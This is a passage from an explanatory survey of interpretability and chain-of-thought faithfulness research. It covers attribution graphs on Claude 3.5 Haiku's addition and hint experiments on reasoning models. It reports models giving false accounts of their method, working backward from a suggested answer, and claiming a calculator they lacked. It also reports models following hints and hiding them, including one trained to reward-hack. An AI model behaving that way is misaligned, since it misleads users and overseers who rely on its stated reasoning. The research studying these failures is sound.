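Liu and colleagues use an agent to describe both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. To find the effects, the agent amplifies the feature and records which next words become more likely. In their example, a feature responds to "cat" and "kitten" but makes "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The two descriptions differed for 70.7 per cent of the features for which the agent could describe both reliably. Some of the differing descriptions were related, like cats and cuteness, and others were not. The agent's descriptions of effects scored 66.7 per cent, against 27.8 per cent for an earlier method. Language models did much of the judging, though a second model agreed with 87.1 per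 cent of the pass-or-fail decisions about effects.

Suppose an engineer finds that a "cat" feature was active before a sentimental answer. A label based only on what triggers the feature suggests that the model was thinking about cats. A description of the feature's effects would point more directly to the answer's tone.

### Labels for features of untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the untrained-network test to feature labels. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the normal model and on versions with random weights. A Llama model with 70 billion weights then described 100 features per autoencoder and took the fuzzing test.

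The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models. But scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word. An earlier study of one-layer networks had found that scores differed between trained and random networks, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smaller models.

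A language model that describes a feature can supply a meaning that isn't there. In a network with random weights, one feature responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in "Tony Stark", a comic-book character. The model described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The feature had nothing to do with authority, and the network had never learned what any word meant.

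Other labels for random networks were accurate, such as one that linked a feature to the word "papers". Autoencoders can find such features because random layers still preserve differences between words, which is also why probes worked on randomised copies of BERT. A label of this kind can correctly describe the text that activates a feature without describing anything the network learned in training.

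Randomising the autoencoder instead of the language model also changes the scores surprisingly little. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. Descriptions of these features scored 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders of the same type. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict" on the method. Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that autoencoders find nothing the model has learned.

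A different measurement did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *i*. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. In random networks, most features stuck to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens while still matching their descriptions. Those are the features most likely to reflect something the model learned, and an average score hides them among the single-word ones.

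## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

A list of the features that were active before a reaction doesn't show how they combined to produce it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace the connections between features for a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

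Researchers asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the researchers traced a different computation inside Haiku.

### Two paths to 95

Haiku estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit at the same time, using largely separate features:

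| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | roughly how large each number is | which digit each number ends in |
| Looking up the pair | "near 36 plus near 60" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

Each result raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and 95 is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. Haiku doesn't need the carried 1 that turns eight tens into nine in the school method, because any estimate between 90 and 100 is good enough to pick out 95. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion methods paper, gives slightly more detail, dividing the estimate into a rough path and a more precise one.

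The features in the middle row work like a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why Haiku can't skip them. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature tried to detect that two numbers add up to 5. Its total for the numbers *a* and *b* would be *h*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*), where *u* and *v* are the contributions of each number, and so

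*h*(1, 4) + *h*(2, 3) = *h*(1, 3) + *h*(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both totals on the left are above the threshold, and at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. Features for particular pairs of inputs get round this problem.

Haiku also uses its addition table in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The "6 plus 9" feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

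### Building an attribution graph

The researchers found these paths with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affected one another on the way to one output token. Making one starts with a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder copies the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder takes what enters the second step of a layer and predicts what comes out, using only a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had described transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion weights in 2024. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer version, in which each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. If *a*(*k*) stands for the feature activations in layer *k*, and *W*(*k*→*l*) for the weights that connect them to layer *l*, the predicted output of layer *l* is

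*ŷ*(*l*) = *W*(1→*l*) *a*(1) + *W*(2→*l*) *a*(2) + … + *W*(*l*→*l*) *a*(*l*)

Training penalises a transcoder for errors and for using many features at once, as it does a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The researchers replace the second step of every layer with the transcoder. The resulting replacement model is easier to interpret than Haiku, but its outputs often differ. For each prompt, they therefore build a local version by measuring the transcoder's error at each point and adding it back as a fixed correction. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. The local version gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

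The graph has a node for each active feature, each input token, each likely output token and each correction, which the researchers call an error node. An edge between two nodes represents a direct effect. For a feature, this is its activation multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt. Since the attention patterns are fixed too, the effects on a feature simply add up. With invented numbers, the inputs to the "6 plus 9" feature might be:

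| Source | Activation | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ends in 6" | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| "ends in 9" | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Error node | | | −0.5 |

The total is 5. If the threshold is 4, the feature is active, but it would be inactive without either of the first two sources.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the less important ones. It ranks each node by its influence on the output along every possible path. If the matrix *A* contains the share of each node's input that comes directly from each other node, ignoring signs, then *A*² covers paths of two steps, *A*³ covers paths of three, and the total influence is

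*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

Keeping the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output makes the graph roughly ten times smaller.

People do much of the rest by hand. They label the remaining features, mostly by reading text that activates them, and group those that play the same part. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, the researchers combined three features that responded to different forms of the word "digital", because only its first letter, D, mattered. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

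### Testing the graph on Haiku itself

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, researchers steer groups of features in Haiku and check the effects on later features and on the answer.

For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features. This weakened the rest of the last-digit path, but the features estimating a sum near 92 stayed mostly active, and Haiku confidently answered 98. If the estimate had depended on a carried 1 from the last digits, disrupting those digits should have lowered it. Reversing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

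The experiment supports the division into two paths better than it supports any exact account of what happens within them. For example, Haiku might have produced the 98 by adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But then reversing the "ends in 9" features should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and Haiku answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues tested a chain of facts in a similar way. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku used both routes. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models often use such shortcuts instead of working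 through the intermediate step. A correct answer with a sensible explanation therefore doesn't show which route a model took.

### How the false explanation could arise

Haiku learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which describe carrying the one, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its weights to improve its answers by whatever method worked. Lindsey and colleagues argue that because these learning processes were different, the explanation needn't match the computation. Haiku's reply has the form of a sincere report but is false, which makes it a confabulation, much like the shoppers' explanations of their choice of stockings.

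This theory is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers traced how Haiku produced the answer "95", not how it produced the sentence about carrying. That sentence is partly right, because Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9 separately from the rest, but it is wrong about carrying the 1 and adding the tens exactly.

A reader could believe Haiku's explanation and never wrongly predict its answers, because Haiku got all the two-digit sums in the researchers' test right, and the school method gives the same answers. In the loan example, a few applicants exposed the explanation as false, but correct sums can't do that here. Mistakes would be more informative, because different methods can produce different errors. For 36 + 59, someone who forgets to carry the one gets 85, while a system that combines a good estimate with the wrong last digit gets something like 98.

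Haiku also had to answer in one word, so it couldn't first write out the steps it later described. A model that writes out each digit and carry before answering can use that text as it goes, so its written steps may be part of the computation.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Written steps can also mislead when they come before the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, and told it they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine directly, but in its written reasoning it gave the value as 0.8, which makes the answer 4. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is actually about 0.755 and the answer about 3.8.

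The graph shows that Haiku worked backward from the suggested answer, although its text reads like a calculation that starts with the cosine and ends with the answer. Features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for 4 divided by 5, which led Haiku to write 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Haiku moved away from 0.8.

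Two other problems contrast with this case. When Haiku needed the same cosine but had no suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out one that their method had missed. For example, Haiku might have favoured certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1. When it needed the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning was faithful, and the graph showed it working out the square root of 64.

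The researchers also varied the suggested answers. For the cosine, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the suggested number. For the square root, it always found 8 as the root of 64 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This test doesn't require access to the activations, and it is enough to show that the suggestion determined the cosine answer. The graph also shows the intermediate step, a division that appears nowhere in the text.

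The method doesn't explain why Haiku used the suggestion at all, because that depends on attention, which the method copies without explaining. The researchers also acknowledge that they had a clear idea of what they were looking for, which an auditor searching for unknown problems would lack. They think their method would very likely miss important hidden reasoning, so an audit that found nothing would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

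### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. Such cases can prove that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, a philosophy paper on AI and consciousness, writes that the study found Haiku "routinely" giving plausible reasoning that didn't match its computation, but a handful of selected examples can't show that this is routine.

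The replacement model is also a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested this approach on a small research model with 18 layers. The replacement built with their largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original on about 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded easy predictions. The figure doesn't apply to Haiku, but Haiku's transcoder was less accurate at reconstructing the layers' outputs, with an error of 21.7 per cent compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model.

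Error nodes make the outputs agree without explaining the difference. They affect other nodes, but they have no readable meaning and no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there. In one test, the model refused a request, written in garbled letters, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

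Graphs can also be nearly useless when the important computation happens in attention. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features for text that follows the letter B, but did not show how Haiku knew that 1945 was right. The researchers had to run further experiments to find features that seemed to mark the correct option.

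Interventions provide the best evidence that a graph applies to the original model, but they are less precise than they may seem. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and used the layer where the effect was largest. They often had to push features well below zero because setting them to zero had too little effect. When one feature feeds directly into another, the experimental method can guarantee the predicted effect, so the informative results are the effects further downstream, especially changes in the answer, such as the change from 95 to 98.

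Ameisen and colleagues also found that, over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the earlier feature off. They then disturbed the original model and its local replacement in the same way. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but diverged considerably over more layers. Long chains in a graph therefore deserve less confidence than short ones.

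The result also depends on the researchers' judgement in labelling and grouping features. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results, but the labels can still be wrong. Addition should be the easiest case to label correctly, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly when each feature is active. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as taking a "6 plus 9" feature for one that meant "the sum ends in 5". Researchers have no such complete plot for features connected with refusals or medical diagnoses.

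Grouping is hard to avoid because single features are often too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. A group labelled "say 'during'" would be a human simplification of many narrower features, and someone else might include different features in it.

### Replications and criticism

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the addition experiment on the same model, but they can try the method on open ones. *circuit-tracer*, a free program, computes and displays attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders, and lets users change features to test the result. Training a transcoder is the step that takes the most computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma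 2 would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight version would take about 3,800 hours.

Neuronpedia hosts a joint account of replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* is one small-scale attempt to repeat the procedure. Such work can show that researchers outside Anthropic can use the method, but it can't confirm what happened in Haiku.

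Evidence from other methods supports the addition result more strongly. Ameisen and colleagues point to work by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons instead of transcoder features and found that language models add by combining many rules of thumb. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from how models represent numbers, found separate information about a number's size and about its remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit. These findings are consistent with Haiku estimating a sum and determining its last digit in parallel.

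*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* makes a more serious criticism. It argues that these transcoders can replace a long chain of steps with several short ones. For example, a model might detect A in one layer, use A to compute B in the next, and use B to compute C in the one after that. The transcoder's feature for A could produce the outputs for B and C directly. The final output would be the same with fewer active features, which the training penalty favors, but the graph would show A causing C without B.

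The researchers demonstrated this in a toy model built from logical operations, where they knew the real circuit. Their evidence from real language models is preliminary. They found that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a case of this kind. They gave their research model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to" to complete. With single-layer transcoders, the graph showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the single-layer version. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the simpler graph is unfaithful.

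This criticism casts more doubt on the number of steps in each of Haiku's addition paths than on the existence of two paths. Disturbing one path left the other mostly intact, and a transcoder that only shortened each path would not explain that.

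## Reasoning models that use a hint and do not mention it

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its sum in one word and described its method afterwards. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Most recent models will do this if the prompt asks them to think step by step. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (both from early 2025), write especially long chains of thought. Their training includes reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs, such as correct final answers, more likely.

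Suppose someone asks a model for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. These steps look like an explanation because they are readable and lead to the answer. They may also help to produce it, since the model can use the 13 when it adds up the sides. But attention also lets the model draw directly on anything in the prompt while it writes the final number, so something in the prompt can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

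In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right one always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question too, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models argued in detail for the wrong options and never mentioned the pattern. The blogger nostalgebraist's essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) describes the experiment as a test of a simple causal picture, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. The results are only rough evidence against that picture, because a bias can change what the reasoning says without appearing in it.

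### Six kinds of hint

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied this idea to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. There were six kinds, shown here for a hint that points to A:

| Kind of hint | What the prompt contains |
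|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is A |
| Consistency | An earlier answer of A, supposedly from the model itself |
| Visual pattern | A visual mark that singles out A |
| Metadata | Data tags that list A as the answer |
| Grader hacking | Code for a marking program that accepts only A |
| Unethical information | A message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system, and that the answer is A |

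The score covers only questions where the model chose another option without the hint and switched to the hinted option with it. The hint probably caused these switches, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The raw score is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions it.

Models answer with some randomness, however, and a few would have switched anyway. Anthropic's researchers corrected for this, and an example with invented counts shows the idea. Take 1,000 four-option questions on which the model did not choose the hinted option at first. After the researchers add the hint, 300 answers move to the hinted option and 60 move to one of the two remaining options. If random switching is equally likely to end at any option, about 30 of the 300 were random as well. Suppose the reasoning mentions the hint in 81 cases, none of them random:

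raw score = 81 / 300 = 27%

corrected score = 81 / (300 − 30) = 30%

The assumption of equal chances can fail when the hint is right, because a second attempt at a question is more likely to reach the right answer than any particular wrong one. If 100 of the 300 answers would have switched anyway, the corrected score would be 81 / 200, or about 40 per cent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warns in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that Anthropic's correction may not account for guessing in all cases.

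### Rates, further training and reward hacking

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

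Anthropic's researchers suspected that the models had little need for written reasoning to answer these questions. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. They hoped it would come to rely more on its reasoning and so mention the hints more often. Its scores for mentioning hints at first rose from their starting values by 63 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and by 41 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The scores then levelled off at 28 per cent on MMLU and 20 per cent on GPQA.

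Another experiment studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers added hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for giving those answers. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in more than half of the test settings it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. One example question asks what increases cancer risk. The options include obesity and fish, and the hint points to fish. The model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

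The reward depended on the answer, so this training gave the model no incentive to mention the hint. A developer who read only the reasoning would probably have missed the cheating. But copying a letter is about the simplest way to cheat, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that harder tasks might force a model to write down more of what it is doing.

### "No" to a question and "no" to its reverse

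Ordinary questions don't usually contain planted hints, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" One answer should be yes and the other no.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It said no, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often said no again, this time explaining that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

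Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten attempts at each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
3. It did worse on the question where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

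Suppose a model is asked "Was film X released later than film Y?" ten times and correctly says yes every time. Asked the reverse, "Was film Y released later than film X?", it wrongly says yes eight times out of ten. Its accuracy is 100 per cent on the first question and 20 per cent on the second. The pair counts if the model also leans towards yes on other questions about release dates.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.5 per cent. Haiku 3.5 had 7.4 per cent, R1 had 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, when it could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning first. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent of their questions are still ambiguous, so the very low rates may be partly due to badly posed questions. When they generated many more answers for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76 per cent of the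 unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

The contradictions may also arise because different wording leads a model to recall different facts. Its reasoning might then accurately reflect what it recalled, even if some of those facts were wrong. In 52 per cent of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the facts were inconsistent but the argument stayed the same. For example, a model might give two release dates for the same film. But in 18 per cent, the model used the same facts and changed its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. Probes could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no in the activations before the reasoning began. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this preliminary evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer and then justify it.

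They also found unfaithful steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem asks for which *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, showed that *n* = 1 works and tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*. The answer is right, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. This is less direct evidence of unfaithfulness than a contradiction between two answers, because a model can guess badly and report the guess too confidently.

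### Newer models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint experiment on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, and the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate.

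The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged a supposed earlier answer of their own in 35.5 per cent of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent, and information from unauthorised access in 79.4 per cent. Young's hints were more explicit than those in Anthropic's study, and R1 itself scored 74.8 per cent with them, so these rates don't show that newer models have become more faithful than the ones Anthropic studied.

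Young also searched for keywords about the hint in the reasoning and in the final answer. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, they appeared in 93 per cent of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. Final answers tend to be short and leave things out, but a user who sees only the answer usually would not learn of the hint.

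*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025. Apart from one model with very few trials, the rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 2 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 48.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures include every question with a hint, even if the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so many of the omissions are harmless. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

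Telling models to look for hints and report them raised the rate of mentions to 100 per cent, but models also appeared to report hints in 68.2 per cent of trials that contained none. Mehta detected mentions by matching words, including "hint" itself, so a statement that there was no hint might have counted as a report of one. When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes more than 99 per cent of the time. Mehta takes this as evidence that they had noticed hints and had not mentioned them. But the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading it.

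Hint experiments also become less informative if models stop following the hints, because the score depends on cases where a hint made the model switch its answer. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85 per cent of the time. Mayne and colleagues expect this kind of test to lose its value as models improve. They quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic admits it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning.

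### The argument of "Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability"

Barez and colleagues build a general argument on findings like these. Their standard for an explanation is faithfulness, at some suitable level of detail, and they divide it into four requirements:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a step, for example by replacing it with its negation, should affect the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer should come from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
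- **Completeness:** the text should include every critical cause.
- **Soundness:** the steps should be valid by the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

Barez and colleagues call the four requirements jointly necessary, but they also say that one of them, soundness, is not strictly necessary, because a model may really have reasoned badly. A faithful report of a bad argument must include its flaws, so the case is stronger without the soundness requirement.

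They claim that chains of thought often fall short of the standard in three ways. A model can follow a hint or a bias and argue for the result, as Haiku did with the cosine. It can make a mistake and silently correct it, for example by giving a triangle's longest side as 16 and then using the right value, 13. Or it can take a shortcut, such as recalling a memorised result, while describing a full calculation. They consider reasoning that follows a hidden hint actively misleading, but say text that omits a shortcut is "lossy, not false" and can still be useful after checking.

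Barez and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning can differ from its computation because the model processes information along many paths at once, while a text presents one step after another. Some paths also duplicate others. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. If the mismatch comes from the architecture, larger models won't necessarily overcome it. This is the weakest part of the argument because, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, much of the evidence comes from small models. It also shows only that a text must leave things out, and the text could still include everything important.

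Finally, they argue that people rely on these texts anyway. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain of thought, published between April 2024 and June 2025. In 21.7 per cent, the method or a safety claim depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40 per cent. The figures for particular fields are rough. For autonomous systems, the share was 63 per cent (17 of 27 papers) in an earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), and 38 per cent (14 of 37) in the later one.

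Barez and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than their title suggests. They want researchers to stop treating a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks, and to report those checks, but they support using it for communication and monitoring. The evidence from hints and reversed questions is enough to show that checks are needed, since even occasional failures mean that a reader can't rely on a given chain of thought without checking it.

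This standard may be too strict, since people also give false reasons, as the shoppers did with their stockings. Barez and colleagues reply that in important matters people's accounts can be checked against documents and other direct evidence, while chains of thought often go unchecked. Researchers are also allowed to inspect a model's activations, whereas law and morality restrict what anyone may do to find out a person's real thoughts.

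### Tasks that need the written steps

A model that reads "the answer is A" can answer A without writing down any reasoning. METR therefore asked whether models would fail to mention a clue that they couldn't use without written reasoning.

METR's researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One is an invented email exchange revealing that the answer is 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. To test whether a clue required written reasoning, they asked the model what it meant without letting it reason in text, using 100 variations. They counted the clue as requiring written reasoning if the model was right at most 1 per cent of the time. For each of the three kinds of Anthropic hint that METR tried, the model was right at least 99 per cent of the time.

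The researchers then attached the clues to maths problems with whole-number answers that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. Guessing was impractical, so a right answer meant the model had used the clue.

METR's findings depend on its definition of faithfulness. The strict definition, like Anthropic's, requires the text to acknowledge the clue. The models did not reliably do this, even when the clue was complex. The relaxed definition also accepts a text that contains every major step of working out the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7 to get 23. This fails the strict test because the model made up the dream, but passes the relaxed one because the text includes the whole calculation. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed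 test.

METR's results are therefore compatible with Anthropic's. A model that needs to write out its steps to reach an answer does so, but it may still misstate where the numbers came from. METR needed an unusual prompt to get the models to follow clues reliably, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention clues more often than they otherwise would.

METR also gave o3, an OpenAI model, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3 per cent of the runs with clues and correctly classified 96.2 per cent of those without. It did nearly as well on trivial clues, probably because an answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a proper derivation. The false alarms could be a burden in practice. If 10 runs in 10,000 used a clue, o3 would detect about all 10 but also wrongly flag roughly 380 others.

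### How much the measure matters

R1's scores show how far results can vary for a single model. The table includes a 2025 study by Chua and Evans, which Barez and colleagues cite:

| Experiment | R1's rate of mentioning hints |
|---|---|
| Mehta, all questions with a hint | 32.3% |
| Anthropic | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, keywords and then three other models as judges | 94.8% |

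The experiments differ in their hints, questions and possibly versions of R1, but Young's two figures come from the same answers. Across all 12 models, the rate of acknowledging hints was 69.7 per cent when judged by Claude Sonnet 4 and 82.6 per cent by keyword matching. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, the figures were 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. The keyword method accepts any matching phrase about what the professor said, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The choice of method also changes how the models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh by one method and first by the other.

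Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that different types of test gave conflicting results. They gave hints to three small models. When the models switched answers, their chains of thought failed to mention the hint at least 80 per cent of the time in every setting. Zaman and Srivastava then ran two other tests on the chains of thought that omitted the hint. They replaced the reasoning with three dots in one test and trained the model to forget one step of the reasoning in the other, each time checking whether the answer changed.

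With Llama-3.2-3B, up to 60 per cent of the chains that had failed now passed the dots test, and at least half of those eligible passed the forgetting test in every setting. Gemma-3-4b did better on the dots test and worse on the forgetting test. The two tests cover largely different cases, because a chain passes the dots test if the answer changes without the reasoning, but is eligible for the forgetting test only if the model gives the same answer without it.

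Passing either test shows that the content of the text is connected to the answer, but not that the text mentions the cause. An argument for fish that omits the hint may still push the model towards fish, and Zaman and Srivastava found that some of a hint's influence did pass through reasoning that never mentioned it. They call such a text incomplete and object to calling it unfaithful. Someone who wants to know whether the model reasoned in the text could accept that distinction, but someone checking for cheating needs to know that the model used the hint.

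Their other evidence for incompleteness is weaker. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would mention it. For a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4b reached almost 90 per cent at *k* = 16. But this number rises with *k* whenever a model mentions hints at all. If one response in eight does so, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

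1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.88

even though a user who reads a single response has only a 12.5 per cent chance of seeing it. For the metadata and visual hints, extra responses made little difference, which fits a consistent omission better than a lack of space.

### Predicting a model's other answers

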